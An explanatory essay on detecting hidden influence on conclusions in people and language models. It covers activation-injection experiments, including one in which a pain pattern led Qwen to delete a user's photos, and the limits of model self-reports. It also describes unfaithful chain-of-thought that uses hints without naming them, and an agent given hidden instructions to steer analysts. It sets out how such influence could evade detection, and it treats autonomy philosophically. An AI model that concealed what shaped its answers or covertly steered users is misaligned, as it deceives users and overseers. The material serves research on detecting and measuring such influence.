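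The disturbance therefore leaves a trace that spreads through the network by itself, and the model only has to learn to use it. A model that does so is still reporting on its own processing, but that is far from explaining why it reached a conclusion. The result was also fragile, since the same model's score fell to 37.7 per cent when the researchers injected the thought at a slightly later layer.

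### An injection that changed behaviour

Noticing a thought about bread matters less than noticing one that alters a decision. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) gave models a pattern that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states, and it had a large effect on what they did. Qwen2.5-32B could press a button that would delete a user's photographs or one that would turn on a desk lamp. It chose to delete the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain pattern, against 16 to 29 per cent with a pattern for sadness. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can feel pain.

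Ferrara injected the pain pattern while models did neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed and offered pain as one of the answers. Qwen2.5-32B never chose it in 2,880 trials. Smaller models almost never chose it, and they did so about as often when they only reread their altered answers without the injection. Continuing the injection while the models answered made little difference. At the strength that earlier researchers had used to change behaviour, no model named pain in more than 1.9 per cent of trials.

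A classifier could still tell pain from sadness in the models' activations at least 98 per cent of the time. An uninjected model that read the altered answers could also recognise the emotion in them. It therefore did better than the injected models, which is an even worse result for self-report than Nisbett and Wilson found in people.

These models were fairly old and small. Ferrara's earlier study, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), tested eight open models from seven families, and none did better than chance at reporting whether somebody had altered its processing. Larger models might do better, but together the results show that an injection can change a model's decisions without the model being able to report it.

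### The anomaly-detection objection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that some models can tell injected trials from ordinary ones, but question what this shows. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only the second would score the same as one that could detect the first.

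To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". They left the activations alone and began the prompt with a long series of statements about a concept, telling the model, for example, that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it said must relate to it. This influence comes entirely from text the model can read, so a model that recognises interference with its activations should answer that there was no injection.

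Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on ordinary and injected trials, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also classified gaslight trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection more often in gaslight trials (48 per cent) than in injected ones (11 per cent), and never in ordinary ones.

This version of the test is slightly unfair because it allowed the model only two answers. A model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi might reasonably answer that someone has put a thought into its mind. So Singh and colleagues also offered a third answer, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt, and explained the difference. The models still failed. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

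With a different wording, Llama-3.1-70B showed some sign of telling injected trials from gaslight trials. It answered "injection" in 40 per cent of injected trials and 17 per cent of gaslight trials. But it attributed 38 per cent of the real injections to the prompt, so its answers were unreliable. The rates also varied widely between concepts.

Other results support the objection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told Qwen that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept. Qwen agreed with this about as readily as with the true description of the experiment, which suggests that it could not identify the kind of interference.

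Still, the models do not react to everything unusual. When Lederman and Mahowald inserted an out-of-place word such as "Bread" into the model's own turn without an injection, the model never reported one. Zou and colleagues put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting its pattern, and models rarely identified its position. When they injected random patterns of the same size, models found the position less often than chance. These controls show that the models respond to some disturbances more than others. But a stray word is a much weaker influence than a page of text about an obsession, so the controls don't address Singh and colleagues' main result.

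In a related test of his own, Lindsey injected a word while the model was reading an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. Models could often do both, so the injection did not simply make them misread the text. But the question told them whether to report the word or the sentence. The gaslight test was harder because they had to work out for themselves where an influence had come from.

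Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection. In their view, a report satisfies Lindsey's criteria if it depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on the model's own text, and isn't just a direct translation of the change into words. Lindsey suggested that an anomaly detector might explain his results, and the gates in Gemma work much like one.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues use a stronger definition, which requires the model to represent its own states as states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large might often be right, but few people would say it was introspecting. Singh and colleagues add that a model could pass their three-way test without introspecting in this sense, and could introspect without knowing where its states came from.

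Whatever the definition, an investigator who wants to know whether an outsider interfered with a model needs to know the source of what the model reports. The objection therefore greatly weakens self-reports as evidence of injection. It matters less if the investigator has the complete prompt and can check it for anything strange. If the prompt is ordinary and the model reports something unusual, interference with its activations becomes a more likely explanation. A chatbot user, who sees only part of the prompt, can't make that check.

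Singh and colleagues tested five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The Claude models that Lindsey used might pass the three-way test, but only Anthropic has the access needed to run it on them. The 20 per cent figure comes from models released in 2025, and the later injection experiments on open models can't show how much Anthropic's newer models have improved.

### What a yes or a no is worth

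Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has injected a thought into a model, and asks the model whether this has happened. If the model behaves like Opus 4.1 at its best, it will answer "yes" for 20 per cent of injections. Its false-positive rate is less certain. Lindsey saw no false positives in 100 trials, but a model with a 3 per cent false-positive rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing none in 100 trials, so 3 per cent is roughly the highest rate consistent with his result.

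Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve an injection and 900 would not. The model would answer "yes" in 20 of the first group and 27 of the second, so a "yes" raises the probability of an injection from 10 per cent to about 43 per cent (20 out of 47). The model would answer "no" in the other 953 cases, 80 of which would involve an injection, so a "no" lowers the probability only to about 8 per cent.

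The same calculation gives very different results for other models and settings. Each row of the table starts from a 10 per cent chance of an injection.

| Model and setting | "Yes" when injected | "Yes" when not injected | Chance of injection after "yes" | Chance of injection after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | 20% | 3% (assumed) | 43% | 8% |
| Qwen 32B, asked plainly | 0.3% | 0.2% | 14% | 10% |
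| Qwen 32B, with the explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 85% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 49% | 4% |

A "yes" from Opus 4.1 could be stronger evidence of an injection than the table suggests. If the model's real false-positive rate were 0.5 per cent, a "yes" would raise the probability of an injection to about 82 per cent. A few hundred more trials without an injection would help to estimate that rate more precisely. Lindsey's 20 per cent also counts only replies that named the right concept, so an investigator who accepted any "yes" might get one after more than 20 per cent of injections.

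A "yes" is also weaker evidence when injections are very rare, because most "yes" answers will then be false alarms. If the chance of an injection is 1 in 1,000, a "yes" with a 3 per cent false-positive rate raises it to less than 1 per cent. Strange prompts add false alarms too. Suppose that a tenth of the cases without an injection had a prompt like those in the gaslight trials, and that the model said "yes" in 20 per cent of those cases. The overall false-positive rate would rise from 3 to 4.7 per cent, and the chance that a "yes" indicated an injection would fall from 43 to 32 per cent.

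A "no" is weak evidence mainly because the model misses many injections. Asking repeatedly does not reliably solve this. Ten "no" answers in a row would bring the probability of an injection below 2 per cent if each attempt had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, but the attempts are not independent, because a model may detect some concepts easily and others never. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, Gemma detected "trees" 97 per cent of the time and "monuments" not at all, so asking it about monuments ten times would reveal no more than asking once. The 20 per cent figure also comes from the layer and strength at which the model did best, and somebody who wanted to avoid detection would choose others.

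Training could make a model's "no" much more informative. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a model to detect 95.5 per cent of injections with no false positives. At that rate, a "no" would lower the probability of an injection from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But according to Ferrara, the skill carried over only to concepts whose patterns were close to those in the training examples. The model might still answer "no" if an attacker used an unfamiliar pattern.

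## How to test whether a conclusion was induced from outside

People and language models often can't say what influenced them, so an investigator needs methods that don't rely on their own accounts. The basic method is a counterfactual test, in which the investigator removes or reverses the suspected influence and checks whether the agent's conclusion changes. If it does, the influence made a difference, even if the agent believes otherwise.

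A counterfactual test can show that an input affected an agent's conclusion. To show that the influence was hidden, an investigator also needs evidence that the agent was unaware of it.

### Reruns and comparison groups

A language model can answer the same question many times from the same starting point, because its weights don't change and nothing carries over between runs unless the software saves the earlier conversation. So a researcher can delete one sentence from the prompt, leave everything else alone, and ask again.

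Nobody can rerun a person's reasoning with the influence removed. Maier could not take a student who had just solved the two-cord problem, erase the swaying cord from her memory and see whether she would solve it again. Experimenters therefore assign different versions of a task to different people at random. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure, so a difference between their conclusions is probably due to the influence. But experimenters see only one of the two answers each person would have given.

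Without random assignment, we can infer very little about an adviser's influence from how often people follow its advice. Suppose a company's records show that in 86 per cent of cases, users picked the option its chatbot recommended. The chatbot may have swayed most of them, or it may have recommended what they already wanted. A formula in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) implies that the share of users who would have followed the chatbot whichever option it recommended could be anywhere from 0 to 86 per cent.

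### The flip rate

The flip rate is the difference between how often people choose an option when the adviser leans towards it and how often they choose it when the adviser leans against it. If everyone ignores the adviser, the flip rate is zero. In the analyst trial, where a coin flip set Claude's lean on each decision, the flip rate was 72 percentage points across the four analytical decisions.

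This fact is about a group, but it also limits what can be true of individual choices. Suppose analysts choosing between options A and B chose A 86 per cent of the time when the agent leaned towards A and 14 per cent when it leaned towards B. Each analyst must belong to one of four types.

| Type | Choice if the agent leans to A | Choice if the agent leans to B |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | A | B |
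| Always A | A | A |
| Always B | B | B |
| Contrarian | B | A |

1. When the agent leans to A, the people who choose A are the followers and the "always A" type. Together they make up 86 per cent.
2. When it leans to B, the people who choose A are the contrarians and the "always A" type. Together they make up 14 per cent.
3. Subtracting the second figure from the first removes the "always A" type, so followers minus contrarians equals 72 per cent.
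4. There can't be fewer than zero contrarians, so at least 72 per cent of analysts are followers. There can't be more than 14 per cent contrarians either, so at most 86 per cent are followers.
5. Of every 86 choices of A under a lean to A, followers therefore made between 72 and 86. That is between 84 and 100 per cent.

So at least 84 per cent of the choices that matched the agent's lean would have gone the other way if the agent had leaned the other way.

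Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general version of this result. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both did occur. If *p* is the rate of the outcome with the cause and *q* the rate without it, and chance decides who is exposed, then

max(0, *p* − *q*) / *p* ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*) / *p*

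With *p* = 0.86 and *q* = 0.14, this gives a lower limit of 0.72/0.86, or about 0.84, and an upper limit of 1. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow these limits without further assumptions. If there are no contrarians, the answer is the lower limit, about 84 per cent.

The rates of 86 and 14 per cent are based on the assumption that the two options were equally attractive, which they may not have been. If the rates had been 95 and 23 per cent, the flip rate would still have been 72 points, but the lower limit would have been 76 per cent for choices of A and 94 per cent for choices of B. The lower limit averaged over all matching choices would still have been 84 per cent.

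The same formula gives a much weaker result for the analysts' final recommendation, where the flip rate was only 17 points. If the two options were equally attractive, at least 29 per cent of the recommendations that matched the lean depended on the lean. Even this figure is doubtful, because the true flip rate may have been zero.

It also improves on the rough estimate for the students who memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon". The pairs doubled the frequency of target answers, so at least half of those answers depended on them. The share could be higher if some pairs also put other students off the target word. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used such a doubling as a test of legal responsibility, because it makes the cause more likely than not to have been necessary.

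### What the calculation assumes

The coin flip is essential because, without it, the people who see a message may already be more likely to reach the conclusion it promotes. Suppose half the visitors to a travel site see a chatbot's paid mention of a hotel, and 60 per cent of them book it, against 30 per cent of the other visitors. If chance had decided who saw the mention, at least half of the bookings by people who saw it would have depended on it. But the chatbot may mention the hotel mainly to people who ask about that part of town. Suppose an experiment shows that 40 of every 100 visitors would book the hotel if nobody saw the mention. Fifteen of these are among the 50 who ordinarily don't see it, so the other 25 are among the 50 who do. Thirty of those 50 actually book, which guarantees only that at least five of the 30 bookings, or a sixth, depended on the mention. Tian and Pearl's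 formula for combining experiments with ordinary records gives the same minimum.

The calculation also treats the measured rates as exact, but they are estimates from only 50 analysts. If the true flip rate were 60 points, the lower limit would be 75 per cent. The calculation assumes that each analyst would have made one definite choice under each lean, and that the lean given to one analyst didn't affect another. It also assumes two options, although *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to more.

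An average of 84 per cent may not apply to a particular analyst. Someone who has measured crop yields per hectare for 20 years may well be an exception. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) explains how dividing people into groups can help. Suppose half the analysts were economists, of whom 100 per cent chose A when the agent leaned to A and 28 per cent when it leaned to B. The other half were agronomists, with rates of 72 and 0 per cent. The averages are still 86 and 14 per cent. But neither group can include any contrarians, because every economist chose A when the agent leaned to A and no agronomist chose A when it leaned to B. The overall answer is therefore exactly 84 per cent, rather than anything from 84 to 100.

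Real data usually help less. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* cites a breast-cancer study of 192 patients. With grouping, the upper limit on the share of patients whose outcome depended on the treatment fell from 23.7 to 16.8 per cent, but the lower limit stayed at zero.

Sometimes nobody knows whether the person was exposed to the influence. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) deals with this by multiplying the probability that the exposure caused the outcome, if it happened, by the probability that it happened. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a reader saw a planted article, and an 84 per cent chance that it caused her opinion if she saw it, the chance that it caused her opinion is 42 per cent.

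### Opposite lean and no adviser

The 84 per cent figure compares an agent that leaned one way with an agent that leaned the other. It is not the share of matching choices that would have been different if the analysts had worked alone. An analyst might choose yield per hectare if left to herself but go along with whatever the agent suggests. If the coin makes the agent favour yield per hectare, she makes the choice she would have made anyway, though she would have switched if the agent had leaned the other way.

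The trial still allows a comparison with working alone. Without an adviser, each follower would make a choice that matches one of the two leans, and the coin assigns her that lean half the time. So the agent changed about half of the followers' choices from what they would have been without an adviser, and at least 42 per cent of all choices that matched the assigned lean would have been different without it.

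This is an average over both options, and the effect could differ greatly between them. If 80 per cent of analysts would choose yield per hectare on their own, at least 7 per cent of the choices that matched a lean towards it would not have been made without the agent, compared with at least 77 per cent of the choices that matched a lean against it. Researchers would need to know what similar analysts choose unaided to measure this difference. The 11 analysts in the trial who worked without AI can't provide that comparison because they chose to work that way and may differ from the others.

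Researchers can design an experiment so that participants also make a decision without the outside influence, for comparison. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians read a series of cases and decided how to treat patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They got AI advice on all but one randomly selected case. This design needs fewer people than one with a separate unaided group, but clinicians who have seen the AI's advice on similar patients may apply it to the case without advice.

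### Recording a view before the advice

People can run a weaker version of the test on themselves by writing down what they think before they ask anyone. Without a written record, they may misremember their old opinions as close to their new ones, as the students in the busing experiment did.

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) recorded people's answers before and after they read an AI's analysis. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. They became more confident in an answer in 35.9 per cent of cases and less confident in 5.1 per cent, and their belief did not change in the other 59.0 per cent. Many knew what had influenced them. Some wrote that they had deferred to the AI as an expert source, and others that it had drawn their attention to a particular cue or to something that might go wrong.

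People sometimes change their minds because they have thought about a question for longer, so a change that follows advice may not be due to the advice. This is why the study of advisers with a hidden aim gave some people a neutral adviser. According to Nonalgorithmic, the odds that a person preferred a worse option were five to eight times as high with a misaligned adviser as with a neutral one. People with a neutral adviser also reconsidered their decision, so reconsidering alone can't explain a difference of that size.

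Before-and-after records also miss two kinds of influence. An adviser can strengthen a view that someone was about to abandon, so the record shows no change. The influence may also come before the first entry, as when an estate agent sees the listing price before recording an estimate. Writing down a view may also make a person reluctant to give it up, so people who keep such records may be harder to influence than those who don't.

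### Logs of sources and edits

A log of what someone read, who sent it and how a document changed can reveal an input she has forgotten. A woman who mistakes a colleague's plan for her own might find it in her notes from their lunch. For a language model, the equivalent is the complete prompt and a record of which text the model generated, since that record is the only sure way to identify a prefill.

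Logs are good evidence of input and source, but poor evidence of effect. A browser history can show that a reader opened a planted article, but not that it changed her mind. Logs also tend to leave out the adviser's own leanings. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) points out that people rarely ask an AI agent what it believed at the start or record those beliefs alongside a decision, and that users may guess wrongly about them. In the analyst trial, a log of the conversation would have contained every argument the agent made, but not the hidden instructions.

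Turner suggests telling an AI assistant to make its analytical choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. When the conclusion comes from a calculation, this also lets anyone with the data rerun the analysis with different choices. Four decisions with two options each give only 16 versions. If the advisory service for farms looked worth keeping in all 16, the agent's leanings on those decisions could not have determined the recommendation. If it looked worth keeping in eight, those leanings might well have determined it.

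### Shared wording

An adviser's phrases may turn up in a person's later reasons, as when 77 per cent of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments. How much this means depends on how often people use the same arguments without hearing them from the adviser. Most people who choose crop yield per hectare will probably mention that it is easy to understand, even without an adviser. A long sentence repeated almost word for word is much better evidence, and so is a repeated mistake. Mapmakers have put invented streets on their maps because a rival who shows the same street must have copied it.

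Researchers can estimate the ordinary rate of overlap from people who got different advice. If 60 per cent of analysts use an argument after the agent makes it and 50 per cent use it after the agent argues the other side, most of the 60 per cent would have used it anyway. Researchers should compare everyone in each group, not just the people who chose the same option. Those who chose it against the agent's advice are probably unusual, and may have thought of unusually good reasons.

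Overlap can also help rule out another explanation for a result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people's choices converged after they talked to a chatbot, and people moved towards the considerations the AI had raised. If the conversation had merely made their choices more random, the choices might still have converged, but people would not have moved towards those considerations.

Even if an analyst's explanation exactly matches an agent's argument, the argument may not have produced her choice. She may have decided first and borrowed the agent's wording when asked to explain. Comparing the wording also misses influence when an argument convinced her but she put it in her own words, or when she was swayed by something other than an argument, such as a price or the order of a list.

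### Staged questioning

Asking people what influenced them is still worthwhile if the questions go from open to specific, as Maier's did. A researcher who began with "Did you see the cord move?" would have told the students what to say. For a trial with a biased adviser, the stages might be:

1. How did you reach your conclusion?
2. Did anything you read or heard affect it?
3. Did the adviser seem to favour one option?
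4. It did favour one. Which do you think it was?
5. What would you have chosen if it had favoured the other?

A person who mentions the adviser at the first stage probably knew about its influence. Someone who mentions it only at the third may have noticed the lean without connecting it to their choice. The fourth question matters because people often stay silent when they are unsure. If the whole group guesses the lean correctly much more than half the time, some of them knew something about it, though they may have worked it out from the question. Comparing the answers to the fifth question with the flip rate shows how well people judge the adviser's effect. If they say they would have changed 10 per cent of their choices and the real figure is at least 72 per cent, they have badly underestimated it.

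Asking people afterwards can't reliably show whether they don't know what influenced them or won't admit it. The Transmitter notes that the estate agents in the experiment with manipulated listing prices averaged seven to nine years' experience and insisted they had relied on the features of the house, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Some may have believed this, while others may have thought it unprofessional to say anything else. Researchers can reduce the problem by paying people for accurate answers to the fourth and fifth questions, which gives them less reason to try to look independent.

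### Process dissociation

Process dissociation is meant to measure unrecognised influence without asking people to report it. The psychologist Larry Jacoby developed it in 1991 to study memory. In a later version, people study a list of five-letter words such as "motel", then see the first three letters of each word. On the inclusion test, they complete "mot" with a word from the list, or with the first word that comes to mind if they can't remember one. On the exclusion test, they must complete it with a word that was not on the list, such as "motor". Someone who writes "motel" on the exclusion test has failed to recognise where the word came from.

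The method assumes that an old word can appear for two reasons. Either the person recollects it from the list, with probability *R*, or it comes to mind automatically, with probability *A*. McCabe, Roediger and Karpicke (2010), in *Automatic processing influences free recall*, give the equations:

- Inclusion = *R* + *A*(1 − *R*)
- Exclusion = *A*(1 − *R*)

On the inclusion test, a person can produce the old word either by recollecting it or because it comes to mind automatically. On the exclusion test, she avoids the word if she recollects it, so she produces it only when it comes to mind automatically and she doesn't recollect it. The probability of recollection is therefore *R* = Inclusion − Exclusion, and the probability that the word comes to mind automatically is *A* = Exclusion / (1 − *R*).

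Suppose people write the old word 60 per cent of the time on the inclusion test and 35 per cent of the time on the exclusion test. Then *R* is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, and *A* is 0.35/0.75 = 0.47. *In defense of functional independence* (Jacoby, Toth and Begg, 1997) reports matching estimates for people who gave the words their full attention. For people who were distracted while studying, *R* was 0.00 and *A* was 0.46, so they wrote the old word about 46 per cent of the time whether they were trying to use it or avoid it. Distraction had removed their ability to recognise the source (*R*) but left the automatic influence (*A*) almost as strong. Some people would write "motel" without having seen the list, so researchers also need the rate for words that were not on it.

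McCabe and colleagues found the same pattern with a task closer to the experiments on unconscious plagiarism. Forty-eight students listened to lists of 20 words from categories such as sports and four-legged animals. Half also watched digits on a screen and pressed a key whenever three odd ones appeared in a row. The distraction reduced the students' ability to recollect the words but not the automatic influence.

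An investigator could adapt this method to opinions by dividing people who had read an article about the bypass into two groups. The first group would list arguments for the bypass, including any from the article, and the second would list only arguments that were not in it. If the second group kept producing the article's arguments, they must have failed to recognise the source. This would be stronger evidence than a denial, because people who recognised an argument would have a reason to leave it out.

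The equations are less trustworthy than the raw error rates because they assume that recollection and automatic influence are independent, so that a word is equally likely to come to mind automatically whether or not the person recollects it. With inclusion at 60 per cent and exclusion at 35, this gives an *A* of 0.47. But if every word that people recollected also came to mind automatically, *A* would be 0.60, and if none did, it would be 0.35. The conclusion that distraction left *A* unchanged therefore depends on this assumption. Jacoby and colleagues argue that even very high correlations between words make little difference in practice. But *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* found that estimates of the supposedly automatic influence changed with the mix of test items and with whether people gave the test their full attention.

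The method has a more serious problem with opinions. In three experiments, Jacoby found that it gave paradoxical results when people generated an answer first and then checked whether they recognised it, which is probably what someone trying to list only new arguments would do. A study of the bypass article should therefore report how often people repeated its arguments on the exclusion test, and put little weight on *R* and *A*.

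### Removing or replacing a model's input

An investigator can rerun a language model without the hint, which Maier couldn't do with his subjects. But the software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model that answers B once and C the next time may have changed its answer by chance. It is better to run the model many times with the hint and many times without it. If it answers C in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and 90 of 100 with it, then by Tian and Pearl's formula at least 78 per cent of the C answers given with the hint depended on it. If the software always picks the most probable token, one rerun should be enough.

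*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected examples of hidden influence by asking a model each question with and without a remark in which the user suggested an answer but said they weren't sure. The researchers kept the cases in which the model was wrong without the remark and right with it, and its reasoning never mentioned the remark. They had to discard only three cases for openly deferring to the user.

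Deleting a passage can also change a prompt's length or layout, so replacing it with something neutral is often a fairer test. Karvonen and colleagues did this when they renamed "max" and "min" in the code that Gemma kept misreading. Different replacements can show which feature of a passage mattered. Changing "a professor thinks the answer is C" to "a professor thinks the answer is B" tests whether the suggested answer had an effect, and changing "professor" to "dog" tests whether the professor's authority did.

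Deleting one input at a time fails as a test when two inputs support the same conclusion. If a model reads two planted web pages that both praise a hotel, it may still recommend the hotel after an investigator deletes either one, so each page will look harmless. Only deleting both would reveal the effect. The number of combinations to test doubles with each suspicious passage, reaching 1,024 for ten passages, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. The same problem makes it hard to judge how much the Allied deception before Normandy influenced German commanders, who already had reasons to expect an attack at Calais.

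### Resampling the reasoning

Rerunning a model from the beginning shows whether a hint mattered, but not where in the reasoning it did its work. *Thought Branches* (2025) tests this by moving pieces of reasoning from one prompt to another. The researchers used a small DeepSeek reasoning model and multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For each question, they picked out one piece of reasoning in which the model gave the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then followed these steps:

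1. Cut the reasoning off after its first sentence.
2. Put that sentence into the model's turn after the same question, without the hint.
3. Let the model continue 100 times, and count how often it reaches each answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

If the professor's answer becomes much more common after a certain sentence, the hint had influenced the text by that point. If the answer stays rare even after nearly all the reasoning, the influence must have come mainly from the hint itself, which is no longer in the prompt.

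Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 10 per cent of the time without a hint and 80 per cent of the time with one. When the reasoning it wrote with the hint is moved to a prompt without the hint, the rate rises from 10 to 60 per cent. The written reasoning alone can therefore produce 50 of the 70 extra percentage points. A reader could find the fault in that reasoning without knowing about the hint, but she would need to see the prompt to account for the other 20 points.

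Zaman and Srivastava also separated the direct effect of a hint from its effect through the reasoning. The balance seemed to depend on the type of hint. Models were more likely to justify an answer afterwards when it was planted in the metadata, whereas more of the hint's effect came through the reasoning when black squares marked the correct options.

This method requires the full reasoning text and permission to write in the model's turn. Outsiders often lack both for the newest commercial models. The examples in *Thought Branches* were chosen by hand, so they can show how a hidden hint works but not how often it works that way.

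### Tools that read activations

An investigator with access to a model's activations can look for influence that doesn't show in its text. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) tested tools that answer questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. The researchers asked a model for the 9,950th to 9,999th prime numbers and checked that it had not memorised them. They then included each answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut" and confirmed that the model could now answer correctly.

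When the researchers asked the model whether it had used any shortcuts, its answer did not reveal that it had, but decoders given its activations and the same question did reveal it. The activations came from the point where the model was reading the user's message, so the decoders may have detected only that the prompt offered a shortcut, not that the model used it. The difference hardly matters here, because the model couldn't have found the answer any other way. It would matter a lot with an easier question, which the model might have answered correctly without the shortcut.

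*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* avoided this problem when it trained classifiers to recognise reasoning that a hint had induced. The researchers removed the hint before recording the activations, leaving only the question and the model's reasoning, so the classifiers could not simply detect the hint. They also shuffled the labels 200 times to measure how well a classifier would do by chance. Overall, they found that detection based on metrics failed where models were wrong, which is where an investigator most needs it.

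A tool that reads activations should also do better than one that reads only the prompt. Singh and colleagues examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did just as well. When the researchers made the labels independent of the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label. An activation reader could likewise succeed just by recognising the kind of question that usually comes with a hint.

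### Testing the adviser

Testing the adviser is sometimes easier than testing the person it advised. To find out whether payment affects a chatbot's hotel recommendations, an investigator could change which hotel pays and keep the guests' requests the same. If the chatbot then recommends whichever hotel is paying, that is good evidence of the recommendation's purpose, which the other methods seldom reveal.

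*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) applied a similar test to AI agents that analyse data. The researchers gave agents opposing beliefs, then the same data and question. The agents reported different and often opposite conclusions in political science, public health, psychology and biology. After exploring the data, they tended to choose a final analysis that supported the belief they had been given. Human researchers had been similarly split over whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state.

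*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) got a different result on that same immigration question. Telling two coding agents to start from an anti-immigration view had no detectable effect, moving each one's average estimate only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. This experiment compared a biased agent with an ordinary one, while the other compared agents with opposite biases, but that could explain at most a modest difference in the size of the effect. The freedom to try many analyses and keep one may matter more.

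The agents in the immigration study changed some of their analytical decisions, though not in the same directions as human researchers with the same view. An investigator who compared only the final estimates would have missed these changes. People showed a similar pattern in the analyst trial, where the effect on their methods was large but the effect was uncertain when the agent argued directly for a recommendation. A counterfactual test should therefore compare the steps as well as the conclusion.

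Changing the adviser's instructions is more informative than changing the task description. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* distinguishes bias towards an agent's prior beliefs from a framing effect, in which the agent reaches a different conclusion from the same numbers when the description changes. The framing effect shows that the conclusion is unstable but doesn't identify the cause.

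### Which method reveals what

Each method can establish a fact that the agent may have missed. Staged questioning and the exclusion test most directly check whether the agent did miss it.

| Method | Unawareness it can reveal | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised groups and the flip rate | Of the effect, across a group | Cannot identify which individuals the influence changed |
| A view recorded before advice | Of the effect, including a forgotten change of mind | Further thought can also change a view |
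| Logs of sources and edits | Of the input and its source | Exposure need not have had any effect |
| Shared wording | Of the source of an argument | People may think of the same argument, or borrow it after deciding |
| Staged questioning | Of any of the four, if the truth is already known | Questions give clues, and people may not admit what they know |
| Process dissociation | Of the source of something remembered | The equations break down when people generate answers and then check them |
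| Removing or replacing a model's input | Of the effect of that input | A second input with the same effect can mask it |
| Resampling a model's reasoning | Of an effect that passes through the written steps | Needs the full reasoning text |
| Reading a model's activations | Of an input, and sometimes of its effect | May detect that a hint was present and not that the model used it |
| Changing the adviser's instructions or incentives | Of the purpose | Needs control over the adviser |

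## Whether an induced conclusion can still be the agent's own

Suppose a coin flip decided which method Claude recommended to an analyst, and she would have used the other method if the coin had landed the other way. The choice could still be hers. People get most of what they know from parents, teachers and books, and that knowledge is still their own. Since an outside cause isn't enough to stop a conclusion from being the agent's own, philosophers have looked for a more specific condition. Most of them have written about desires and values, in debates about autonomy, or governing oneself. Their answers fall into two families.

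Structural views ask whether an attitude fits what the agent endorses now. Harry Frankfurt, the best-known defender of such a view, imagined two drug addicts who will both take their drug whatever they think about it. As Talbert (2009) explains in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, one is content to have the craving, while the other opposes it and feels it as alien. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict has made the craving his own, because he not only wants the drug but approves of wanting it. In Frankfurt's view, if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits reasonably well with the rest of his mind, then for his moral responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". Alfred Mele (2025) quotes this passage in *Moral Responsibility* to disagree with it.

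On historical views, autonomy also depends on how the attitude arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) credits Gerald Dworkin with the idea that self-rule has two parts: the capacity to govern oneself, and deliberation that others have not manipulated. Later historical views differ on which kinds of history matter.

### Ann and Beth

Mele contrasted the two families with a story from 1995. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that many other things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Persuasion fails, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values overnight and erase any that compete with them.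 Neither woman knows about this. Beth now works as hard as Ann does, and when she reflects on her priorities, she fully approves of them.

On a structural view, Beth's devotion to philosophy is as much her own as Ann's is. Most people find this hard to accept, but Frankfurt accepted the same conclusion about such cases. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Manipulated Agents*, a review of a later book by Mele, suggests that he could avoid this conclusion by saying that a manipulated person isn't herself and so doesn't really identify with her new values. But the brainwashers left Beth with nothing that clashes with those values. The only ground for saying that she isn't herself is what they did to her, which is a historical ground.

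Defenders of historical views usually say that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain her values. The smell of a bakery also bypasses those capacities when it makes someone want a bun, but *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that defenders of the bypassing view needn't think that every such influence removes responsibility.

Mele therefore limits his own condition to extreme cases. In his view, an agent isn't morally responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

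1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
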